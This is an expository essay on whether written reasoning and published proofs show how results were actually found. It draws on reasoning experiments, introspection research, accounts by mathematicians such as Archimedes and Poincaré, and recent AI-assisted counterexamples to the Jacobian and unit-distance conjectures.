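The task is to say where the fork is in relation to the cup. Only one layout fits the premises, with the plate, spoon and knife in a row from left to right, so the fork is on the left of the cup. If the first premise is changed to "The spoon is on the right of the knife", two layouts fit, because the plate and the knife are both to the left of the spoon but could be in either order. The fork is still on the left of the cup in both. A proof of this uses only the last three premises, which haven't changed, so a rule theorist should expect the two problems to be equally hard. But people gave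 more correct answers when only one layout fitted.

Rips replied that the irrelevant first premise might have sidetracked people, and that the instructions might have encouraged them to form images. It is unclear why an irrelevant premise would sidetrack them more in one problem than in the other. Walter Schaeken and colleagues later found the same difference in problems about the order of events, including problems with no irrelevant premise. Braine conceded that "much reasoning does use mental models". Since both problems have the same right answer and it can be derived in the same way, this experiment is evidence about how people reach correct conclusions, not just about why they fail.

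Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird had 20 people judge whether descriptions of this kind matched diagrams, then gave them a surprise memory test. People ranked four descriptions by how closely each resembled the one they had heard: the original, a different description of the same layout, and two descriptions of other layouts. When the original fitted only one layout, they ranked both correct descriptions above the wrong ones on 88 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent when it fitted more than one. But they ranked the original above the reworded version on only 68 per cent of trials when it fitted one layout, compared with 88 per cent when it fitted more than one. When there was only one layout, people seem to have remembered it but forgotten the sentences. Because the test concerned understanding descriptions, it is more direct evidence that people build models than that they use them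 to deduce things.

The model theory also predicts some surprising mistakes, because it holds that people represent what is true in each possibility and tend to forget what is false. Suppose exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

When told that only one of several statements about a hand of cards is true, most people say that the hand could contain an ace. It couldn't, because an ace would make two of the statements true. People will make this mistake if they imagine each statement being true without considering that the others must then be false. Rule theories don't predict the mistake, because they contain only valid rules. Johnson-Laird thought such fallacies might settle the dispute over existing theories, but he conceded that no result could exclude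 every possible rule theory, since a program written in formal rules could carry out the model theory itself. Anderson had made the same kind of point about images and propositions.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird call it "a small disaster" that by 2012 there were 12 theories of how people reason with syllogisms. They combined the results of six experiments covering all 64 possible pairs of premises. For each pair, people could draw one of eight conclusions or say that nothing followed. The researchers scored seven of the theories by the proportion of predicted responses that occurred and the proportion of unpredicted responses that did not occur. They concluded that none of the 12 theories, including Johnson-Laird's own, gives an adequate account.

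People differ in how many valid conclusions they draw and in how they reach them. In two groups of 20 students, one in the United States and one in Italy, the best drew 85 per cent of the valid conclusions and the worst 15 per cent. When Monica Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird gave people cut-out shapes to reason with, different people reached the same result through different sequences of operations, and the same person varied from one problem to the next. A theory could therefore predict a group's answers quite well and still be wrong about how a particular student solved a particular syllogism.

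### When belief and logic disagree

Evans and colleagues wanted to know how much people rely on the premises and how much on what they already believe. They kept the conclusion about addictive things and cigarettes but swapped two terms in the premises:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is as believable as before, but it no longer follows. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. The researchers also used valid and invalid arguments for a conclusion that most people find hard to believe, that some cigarettes are not addictive. They told participants to assume that the premises were true and to accept only what necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who accepted each type of conclusion.

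| Type of argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Both believability and validity had a large effect on which conclusions people accepted. But in the first experiment, 92 per cent accepted believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. As a group, then, the people who were right about the valid argument provide no evidence that its validity made any difference to them. Validity had its effect mainly on unbelievable conclusions, which people accepted far more often when they were valid.

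The second and third experiments ruled out several less interesting explanations. The first experiment had buried the premises in a passage of about 80 words, so in the second the researchers gave some participants only the premises. Others thought aloud, explained their answers afterwards or said nothing, and the pattern was much the same in every group. The third experiment used stricter instructions and varied the arrangement of the terms, so that people could not identify valid arguments by noticing which term followed "some".

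Whether an argument is valid affects people's judgments more when its conclusion is unbelievable. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two explanations. People may accept believable conclusions without much thought and examine the argument only when the conclusion is unbelievable. Or they may misunderstand logical necessity, and fall back on belief when the premises allow a conclusion without guaranteeing it. When the invalid conclusions contradicted the premises, validity no longer had a larger effect for unbelievable conclusions. This favours the second explanation, because that misunderstanding can't arise when the premises rule the conclusion out.

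*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses inspection times, which record how long people look at parts of a problem, to argue that belief and logic operate in parallel. On this account, people notice the conflict between the two and then need time to resolve it. If so, someone who answers according to her belief may still have done some logical reasoning.

### Henle's defence

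The psychologist Mary Henle denied that experiments of this kind reveal faulty reasoning. She held that people who give wrong answers have usually misread a premise, added one of their own, or not accepted the task of judging the argument apart from its content. Their inferences may be valid given the premises as they understood them.

Many people misread "All A are B" as also meaning that all B are A. Someone who reads it that way can validly infer from "All A are B" and "All C are B" that all C are A, which doesn't follow from the premises as a logician reads them. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) could account for 80 per cent of students' decisions in one experiment by applying rational rules to the students' own readings of the premises.

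Evans and colleagues answered by using only premises that begin with "no" or "some" and that mean the same when reversed. If no cigarettes are inexpensive, then no inexpensive things are cigarettes, so reversing the premise does not introduce an error. Belief still had a large effect. They also questioned how well earlier experiments from Revlin's group had separated logic from belief. In one problem, the logically correct answer was that some Arabian sheikhs are not US governors. That is also true, so people could choose it without setting a belief aside.

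Johnson-Laird objected more generally that there are no independent ground rules for deciding whether a mistake comes from bad logic or from something else. If the only evidence that someone misread a premise is that she got the answer wrong, then Henle's defence can accommodate any mistake.

This objection is strong against the general claim but weaker against claims about particular misreadings, because experimenters can test some of those separately. Stephen Newstead and Richard Griggs asked people whether "All B are A" follows from "All A are B", and about a third said that it does. Keith Stenning and Richard Cox gave people a set of such one-premise inferences, and the answers partly predicted what the same people concluded from full syllogisms. If Newstead's group is right that people misunderstand necessity, some of the belief bias is also a misreading, but of the instructions rather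 than a premise. Belief still had an effect under the stricter instructions of the third experiment, so any such misunderstanding is hard to correct through instructions alone.

If Henle is right about a given student, a valid derivation describes the student's thinking, but it is not the one in the answer book. Henle's defence also applies to correct answers, because a student can misread a premise and still reach the right conclusion if it also follows from the misread premise.

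### Right answers from short cuts

Peter Wason's selection task, introduced in 1966, is the best-known demonstration that people find conditionals difficult. Participants see four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

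The answer is the A and the 3, since only a card with an A and no 2 could break the rule. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 2. Wason at first thought they were trying to confirm the rule when they should have been trying to refute it.

Evans tested this by putting a negative into the rule, such as "If a card has a G on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other." Most people then choose the G and the 4, which is correct, because a card with both would break the rule. People who were only trying to confirm the rule would not have made this choice. Evans's chapter explains both results by matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. This tendency leads to the wrong answer for the original rule and the right answer for the negative one. An experimenter who used only the negative rule might have concluded that people understand the logic of conditionals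 well.

Familiar content can also produce correct choices. When the rule is that people drinking beer must be over 18, most participants correctly check the beer drinkers and the people who are under age. They may be reasoning from the meaning of "if" or from what they know about permission, and psychologists have proposed several other explanations. In an experiment by Ken Manktelow and David Over, the rule was "If you tidy your room then you may go out to play". Participants who took the mother's point of view looked for a child who had played without tidying, while those who took the child's looked for one who had tidied and was not allowed to play. Both groups had the same rule, so their choices must also have depended on something other than its wording, such as who might be cheating whom.

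Shortcuts can also produce many correct answers on syllogisms. Of the 64 pairs of premises, 37 have no definite conclusion about how the two outer categories are related, so someone who always answered "nothing follows" would be right 58 per cent of the time. Johnson-Laird describes people who come close to this. They give that answer whenever a problem allows more than one model, and are right "for the wrong reasons" when nothing follows. On the remaining 27 pairs, most valid conclusions have the form that the atmosphere hypothesis predicts. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird therefore treat the pairs with no valid conclusion as the crucial test of that hypothesis. The hypothesis always predicts a conclusion, but people often say correctly that none follows.

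Asking people to produce a conclusion instead of judging one helps to show where they start. In an experiment by Johnson-Laird and Mark Steedman, 15 participants concluded from "Some A are B" and "All B are C" that some A are C, and only two concluded that some C are A. When the experimenters rearranged the premises so that the terms ran in the other direction, 16 concluded that some C are A and one that some A are C. Both conclusions are valid and mean the same thing, but the order of their terms shows that the arrangement of the premises influenced how people reached them. Morley, Evans and Handley study this effect together with belief bias in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*. Sensitivity to the arrangement of the premises suggests that people work forward from them, while sensitivity to whether the conclusion is believable suggests that they work backward from it.

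### Quick answers and considered ones

Evans and others explain many of these results with dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow thinking that relies on working memory. In the most popular version, an intuitive answer comes to mind first, and slower reasoning may then check and correct it. People who have very little time, or who must remember something else while they reason, give fewer logical answers and show more belief bias, as one would expect if correct answers depended on slow reasoning.

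But comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one doesn't show what any individual thought first. To find out, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a two-response method in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then take as long as they like to answer the same problem again. In later versions, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tried to minimize deliberation by setting a strict deadline for the first answer and having participants remember a pattern of dots while giving it.

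For each problem on which logic conflicts with intuition, a participant can then be right both times, wrong both times, or right only once. If slow reasoning normally corrects a wrong intuition, most people who end up right should have been wrong at first. In 2017, Bago and De Neys found that people whose final answers to syllogisms and probability problems were correct had usually been correct from the start. In seven further studies, published in 2019, they used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. Most people got it wrong both times, but many of those who finished with the right answer had already given it under pressure.

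Bago and De Neys also asked people to justify their answers. Those who were right straight away often struggled to explain why until they had had time to think. They could then give a correct explanation, which they had worked out themselves after reaching the answer. People may produce written derivations in the same way.

However, a person who has solved many similar problems may answer in a second or two by real inference rather than by guessing. The two-response method shows when someone had an answer, which rules out slow deliberation as its source, but not whether a rule, a model or a familiar pattern produced it.

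Some researchers went further and claimed that people can sense validity without trying. Kinga Morsanyi and Simon Handley reported in 2012 that people who were only asked how much they liked a statement liked it better when it followed from the statements before it. *Intuitive logic revisited* replicated this result, but the effect disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the content of the conclusions. A reanalysis of three studies without that problem, with 287 participants, also favoured no effect. These findings weaken the case for an effortless feeling for logic, but they do not refute those of Bago and De Neys, whose participants were trying to solve the problems.

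### Can people say how they reasoned?

In 1975, Wason and Evans asked people to explain their choices in the selection task. With the ordinary rule, people who chose the matching cards said they were looking for a combination that would make the rule true. With the negative rule, people who chose the matching cards said they were looking for one that would make it false, which is the explanation a logician would give. But if matching determined both choices, people were supplying whatever reason suited the cards they had already picked, and the correct explanation is no better evidence of how they chose than the mistaken one.

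In a follow-up a year later, Evans and Wason gave people the problem with a supposed solution and asked them to justify it. Different groups received different solutions, most of them wrong, and people justified the wrong ones readily and confidently. The experimenters knew that the reasons people gave could not have led to the choice of solution, because the experimenters had made that choice.

In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually brushed against a cord so that it moved. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of it. Some said it had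 just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described an elaborate image of monkeys swinging through trees.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper "Telling More Than We Can Know" used Maier's experiment as part of a general argument that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, they argued, people pick a cause that seems plausible. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

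On this view, even a true report may not come from introspection. If the real cause of a judgement is also the one anybody would guess, people will name it correctly without having observed their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson supported this with experiments of the kind Buller mentions, in which outsiders gave much the same explanations as the participants.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticized this argument in 1978, pointing out that an experimenter discovers many of these influences only by comparing groups of people who saw different things. A shopper sees one arrangement of stockings and can't make that comparison, so her failure to report the effect of position may be a failure to guess the result of an experiment. Ben Newell and David Shanks later added that her answer might be true. If she examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed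 worse than the previous one, she would usually end up with the pair on the far right. Position would influence her choice by setting the order of comparison, but her reason would still be quality.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in a different way in 1980. They distinguished saying what one is thinking from explaining why one thought it. Someone who thinks aloud can report what she is attending to at that moment, such as a number she is carrying or a card she is considering. If an experimenter later asks her what caused her answer, she has to remember, and often to theorise. Most of the reports that Nisbett and Wilson criticised were of the second kind. Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud can miss steps that have become automatic, since people may not attend to them. A 2011 analysis of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best found that thinking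 aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, whereas having to explain their thoughts tended to change it.

Evans and colleagues studied belief and logic by asking people to think aloud while solving syllogisms. Some people mentioned a premise and then the conclusion, some mentioned the conclusion and then a premise, and others mentioned no premise. The table shows how often each group gave the answer that matched their beliefs when logic required the opposite.

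| What people mentioned aloud | Valid but unbelievable: rejected (%) | Invalid but believable: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 70 | 73 |
| Conclusion, then premises | 48 | 78 |
| Premises, then conclusion | 30 | 54 |

People who started from the premises were the least influenced by belief, which is good evidence that the order of their remarks reflected something about how they were thinking. The order is better evidence than the content of an explanation, because they were probably not choosing it to make a good impression. But belief still affected them, and more than half accepted a believable conclusion that did not follow, even after going through the premises aloud.

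The reports also helped explain some odd mistakes. In the second experiment, six of the people who gave reports accepted a conclusion that was both invalid and unbelievable, an answer that neither logic nor belief favours. All six had mentioned both premises, and none had mentioned anything irrelevant. The simplest explanation is that they set their beliefs aside, reasoned from the premises and made a mistake. They stuck to deduction more closely than many of the people who got the easy problems right.

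In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The arguments were about different topics and had their premises arranged differently. People who accepted one argument were hardly any more likely to accept the other. The participants therefore could not be divided into those who reasoned and those who went by belief, and knowing how someone reasoned on one problem did little to help predict how they reasoned on the next.

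People who never mentioned a premise aloud also showed signs of logic. They answered in line with their beliefs on 86 and 98 per cent of the problems where logic supported the same answer, but on only 70 and 73 per cent of those where it did not. The premises must therefore have influenced some of their answers.

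## Does a mathematical proof show how the result was found?

A mathematician may work on a theorem for months and then publish a proof that leaves out most of that work. Some mathematicians have also described how they found their results, so readers can compare those accounts with the proofs.

### Archimedes' balance

In the third century BC, Archimedes sent Eratosthenes a treatise now known as the *Method*. He wrote that some results had first become clear to him by a mechanical method, but that he had to prove them by geometry afterwards because the first method did not amount to a proof. He added that it is easier to find a proof when one already has some knowledge of the answer.

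His first example is the area between a parabola and a line that cuts across it. In modern terms, the curve y = x(1 − x) meets the horizontal axis at 0 and 1, and the line y = 1 − x touches the curve at x = 1. This line and the two axes enclose a triangle. At a distance x from the vertical axis, a thin vertical strip of the triangle has height 1 − x, and a strip of the parabolic area has height x(1 − x), which is x times as much.

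Now imagine a balance with its pivot on the vertical axis. By the law of the lever, the triangle's strip, left where it is at distance x, balances the parabola's strip if that hangs at distance 1 on the other side. This is true of every strip, so the whole triangle balances the whole parabolic area hung at distance 1. The triangle has an area of 1/2, and its centre of gravity lies 1/3 of the way along from the pivot. Therefore:

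parabolic area × 1 = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

The largest triangle that fits inside the curve has base 1 and height 1/4, so its area is 1/8. The parabolic area is four thirds of that.

Archimedes published two proofs of this result in another work, *Quadrature of the Parabola*. One still uses a balance, but more carefully. The other fills the parabolic area with triangles. Each round of triangles adds a quarter of the area the previous round added, so the total approaches 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of the first triangle's area. Archimedes then shows that any other value leads to a contradiction. Nothing in this second proof indicates that he had used weighing.

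Archimedes proved his results about the sphere in the reverse of the order in which he found them. The *Method* explains that he first found the sphere's volume by weighing, and that this gave him the idea that its surface is four times the area of its largest circle. In *On the Sphere and Cylinder*, he proves the surface result first and then uses it to prove the volume result.

Archimedes' *Method* was lost for centuries before Johan Ludvig Heiberg read it in 1906, on parchment that a scribe had reused for a prayer book. Until then, mathematicians had Archimedes' proofs but could only guess how he had found the results. In the seventeenth century, John Wallis suspected him of hiding this on purpose.

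The treatise is good evidence of how Archimedes found the result, though he wrote it afterwards. Anyone can check that its argument leads to the answer, and he had little reason to invent a less rigorous route than the one he had published. It may still be a tidied version of his reasoning, and he could have guessed the answer, four thirds, before he thought of the balance.

### Sudden ideas and wordless thought

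Henri Poincaré described a very different experience in a lecture on mathematical invention, which he included in *Science and Method* (1908). Almost thirty years earlier, he had spent two weeks trying to prove that what he called Fuchsian functions could not exist. These functions keep the same value when certain transformations change their variable, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when one adds 360 degrees. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist, and he wrote out the results in only a few hours.

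He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it suddenly occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He continued his conversation without checking the idea, but felt completely certain of it and verified it when he got home. Later, after failing to make progress on some questions in arithmetic, he went to the seaside, where another connection with the same geometry occurred to him just as suddenly during a walk on the cliffs.

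Poincaré concluded that the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas from earlier conscious work, and he thought that a sense of mathematical beauty selects the few that reach consciousness. He considered a simpler explanation, that rest refreshes the mind, but thought unconscious work more likely. He insisted that unconscious work produces results only after a period of deliberate effort, even if that effort seems fruitless, and that deliberate work must follow to check them. He also admitted that the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong, and that mathematicians discover this only when they try to write the proof.

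In 1880 Poincaré sent several supplements to an essay he had entered for a prize of the Paris Academy of Sciences. Jeremy Gray and Scott Walter published them in 1997. The supplements show that he began using non-Euclidean geometry in his work on these functions in 1880, so he seems to have remembered correctly what he discovered, but they cannot confirm what he was thinking on the omnibus.

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard took up the subject in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He described what he pictured while following Euclid's proof that there is a prime number greater than 11. The proof multiplies the primes up to 11, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310, and adds 1. Dividing 2,311 by any of those five primes leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides it must be greater than 11. Hadamard set out his images beside the steps:

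| Step of the proof | What Hadamard pictured |
|---|---|
| Take the primes from 2 to 11 | a confused mass |
| Multiply them together | a point rather far from the mass |
| Add 1 | a second point just beyond the first |
| The result has a prime divisor | a place somewhere between the mass and the first point |

The images contain no numbers or reasons. Hadamard said they helped him keep the whole argument in view at once. Nobody could reconstruct the proof from the images alone, or the images from the proof.

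Hadamard also asked other mathematicians, mostly in the United States, how they thought. Nearly all of them said they used vague images and avoided words, though George Birkhoff thought in algebraic symbols and George Pólya found that a well-chosen word often brought the decisive idea. Albert Einstein replied that words did not seem to play a part in his thinking and that he had to search for them laboriously later.

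### Asking more mathematicians

In the 1990s Leone Burton, a researcher in mathematics education, interviewed 70 research mathematicians in Britain and Ireland, half of them women. Most spoke of something like intuition or insight as an important part of coming to know new mathematics. Some thought mainly in pictures, some in symbols, and some in terms of the connections between ideas, and many combined these.

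In a study published in 2004, Bharath Sriraman interviewed five mathematicians and found that their work fitted four stages: preparation, incubation while the problem is set aside, sudden illumination, and verification. This agrees with Poincaré, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Sriraman drew some of his questions from Hadamard, and the psychologist Graham Wallas had based the four stages partly on Poincaré's account. Alexandra Van-Quynh has since collected pure mathematicians' detailed descriptions of how they experienced particular moments of intuition. This is better than asking general questions about working habits, because people answering a general question can easily describe how they think mathematicians work instead of how they themselves work.

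All these reports are recollections, often from many years later, and nearly all describe successes. Nobody has counted the ideas that came to mathematicians during a break and turned out to be false, or the problems they set aside and never solved. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether taking a break helps solve a problem.

A sudden idea may also be the end of an unnoticed deduction. Poincaré had spent weeks manipulating his transformations and already knew non-Euclidean geometry. He may have recognised the same formulas in both places by a quick, well-practised inference, just as some people give the correct price of the ball before they can explain it. The experiments on self-report described earlier give no reason to think he could have observed this, and his theory about a sense of beauty is a conjecture about events he says he was not conscious of.

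His report is much stronger evidence about what he was conscious of. He could notice that he had an idea and believed it before he had worked through a proof, even without knowing what caused the idea. Archimedes could likewise remember that he had used a balance. Such reports can establish that someone did not consciously go through the published proof on the way to the result, but not that no deduction took place.

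### A counterexample with no published history

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, refuted a conjecture from 1939 in a short social media post. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which he thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable for working on it during the football World Cup final. The post gives a formula but doesn't explain where it came from.

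Ott-Heinrich Keller's Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map moves each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates come from x, y and z by addition and multiplication alone. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally. Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map. In one dimension it can, because only a map of the form ax + b has a constant slope, and subtracting b and dividing by a reverses it.

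A counterexample needs a constant, non-zero determinant and two points that land in the same place. Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed this with the proof checker Isabelle. The other half is easy to check by hand. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are zero, so the first coordinate of the output is −1/4 and the other two are 0.

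Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. The new coordinates are:

- First: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so the map has no inverse.

The check takes a few minutes and doesn't show how anyone would think of the map. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that it looks like a massive miracle. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven has 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the map give at most 360 to choose. Tao concluded that a brute-force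 search was highly unlikely to find the map.

This inference from the finished map to the process behind it is reasonable, but it rules out only the crudest kind of search. Someone who searched only maps with a certain structure might have very few coefficients left to find.

### Why the map works

In the rest of the post, on his blog What's new, Tao explains the map by multiplying polynomials. The product of a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et², in the variables s and t, is a cubic. Most cubics split into three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been L, with the product of the other two as Q, so multiplication sends three different pairs of L and Q to the same cubic.

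But the multiplication is reversible locally. If L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to L. The product still doesn't fix the scale of L and Q, since doubling L and halving Q leaves it unchanged. Tao removes this ambiguity with the condition a²e − abd + cb² = 1, which also guarantees that L and Q share no root. He then considers only products in which the coefficient of s²t is 1. These two conditions on the five coefficients leave three dimensions.

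The points checked above are an example of this, and they all correspond to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factorises as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The point with x = 0 has t as its linear factor, the one with x = 1 has s − t/2, and the one with x = −1 has s + t/2 with its sign reversed. The three points land in the same place because they are three ways of factorising the same cubic.

However, the conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, and the pairs that meet Tao's two conditions form a curved set in five-dimensional space. A polynomial change of variables flattens this set completely. Tao verified this by calculation and wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

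Within two days of the announcement, mathematicians had begun to explain the map. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, which he had also found using AI, one day after Alpöge. David Speyer soon gave another, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) then constructed new counterexamples in every dimension above two. These new examples are a good sign that mathematicians now understand why such maps exist, but they are not evidence that Fable thought about tangent lines or the factors of a cubic.

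### Guesses about the search

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have published a record of Fable's search. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment for *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). In an online discussion of a post by j2kun, one commenter complained that Alpöge and Mathew had decided not to share the conversation with Fable. The commenter also suspected that an older construction by Vitushkin had been in the model's training data, or even in the prompt, which nobody can check without the conversation. The commenter noted that there was still a gap between that construction and a counterexample.

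Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, gave the most careful reconstruction in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, and set out to show how someone could have found it without AI. He starts from the fact that no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials. A map with a constant determinant and a coordinate that factorises must therefore be a counterexample.

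He set the third coordinate to x + x²y + x³z and assumed that z appears only to the first power in the other two. He then worked through the determinant one power of z at a time. Whenever the equations left him a choice, he took the simplest option. This left three unknown numbers, and one of them, λ, had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

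Van den Essen's derivation shows that the 1,329 conditions need not be an obstacle to someone who makes the right assumptions. But he made those assumptions knowing that they would work. He considered coordinates that factorise because a former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed out that the third coordinate of Alpöge's map factorises. Someone without the answer would have faced many other choices that looked equally simple and had no reason to expect any of them to succeed.

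In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit showed the map to one copy of Fable, had it write hints that did not give the answer away, and gave the hints to a second copy that had not seen the map. He had the first copy remove some detail when the second succeeded and add more when it failed. The final hints included looking in three dimensions and looking for a map that sends three points to one, not two to one. SonOfLilit is not a mathematician and warns readers to treat his account with caution. His experiment suggests that Fable can find the map from hints like these, but a copy that knew the answer wrote them.

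Others have explained parts of the map without proposing how it might have been found. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use some simple properties to derive which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but leave open how to explain their coefficients.

### A disproof with an edited record

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released much more about how one of its models solved a problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing has many such pairs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a spacing of 1/5. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point in the middle of the grid then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, four along its row and column and eight on diagonals. With larger grids and better spacings, the number of pairs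 grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement makes it grow much faster than that.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many pairs of points are the same distance apart because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. The number of ways depends on the whole number's prime factors. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes in an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems.

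OpenAI published the proof along with a companion paper by nine mathematicians and what it called an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* calls the abridged version a "rewritten summary" and reports that OpenAI did not release the original output. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how much it had removed. The published proof also differs from what the model first wrote. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

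The edited text still shows things that the proof does not. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, noticed that a large majority of the thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and moved on from each quickly. After a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it settled on the crucial idea and worked methodically towards the proof. In another passage, it observed that the best arrangements might involve equations of enormous degree, which could be a source of counterexamples.

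The proof uses a series of number systems in which each step triples the degree. The mathematicians found doubling a little simpler and could see no clear reason for the choice, but the chain of thought includes a line about possible "nuisances" with doubling that disappear with tripling. Someone who wrote the reasoning afterwards merely to make the proof look natural would have had little reason to include this line, so it is modest evidence that the chain of thought and the proof came from the same process.

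Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored ideas less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might be going on behind each written step. If so, even the unedited text would be an incomplete record. Researchers have directly tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

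The published text also describes only one attempt, which succeeded. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran the problem again with different amounts of computing, and even with the most, the model solved it only about half the time. Readers cannot compare the successful attempt with the failed ones, and the stories of Poincaré and Hadamard have the same weakness.

The companion paper does include some human failures. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems of limited size. He thought of letting them grow, but found the idea daunting because such calculations take a long time and often lead nowhere. Sawin explains that the obvious approach, generalising Erdős's grid to another fixed number system, leaves the main part of the estimate exactly the same, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the right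 experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but that nobody had a reason to do so. These remarks explain why a proof that looks natural afterwards was hard to find, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a different system that later reached the central structure of OpenAI's proof. The system runs many AI agents on a problem and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and took 15 rounds of exploration. The OpenAI model had worked without any such framework. A reader could not tell from the two arguments alone which one took 15 rounds.

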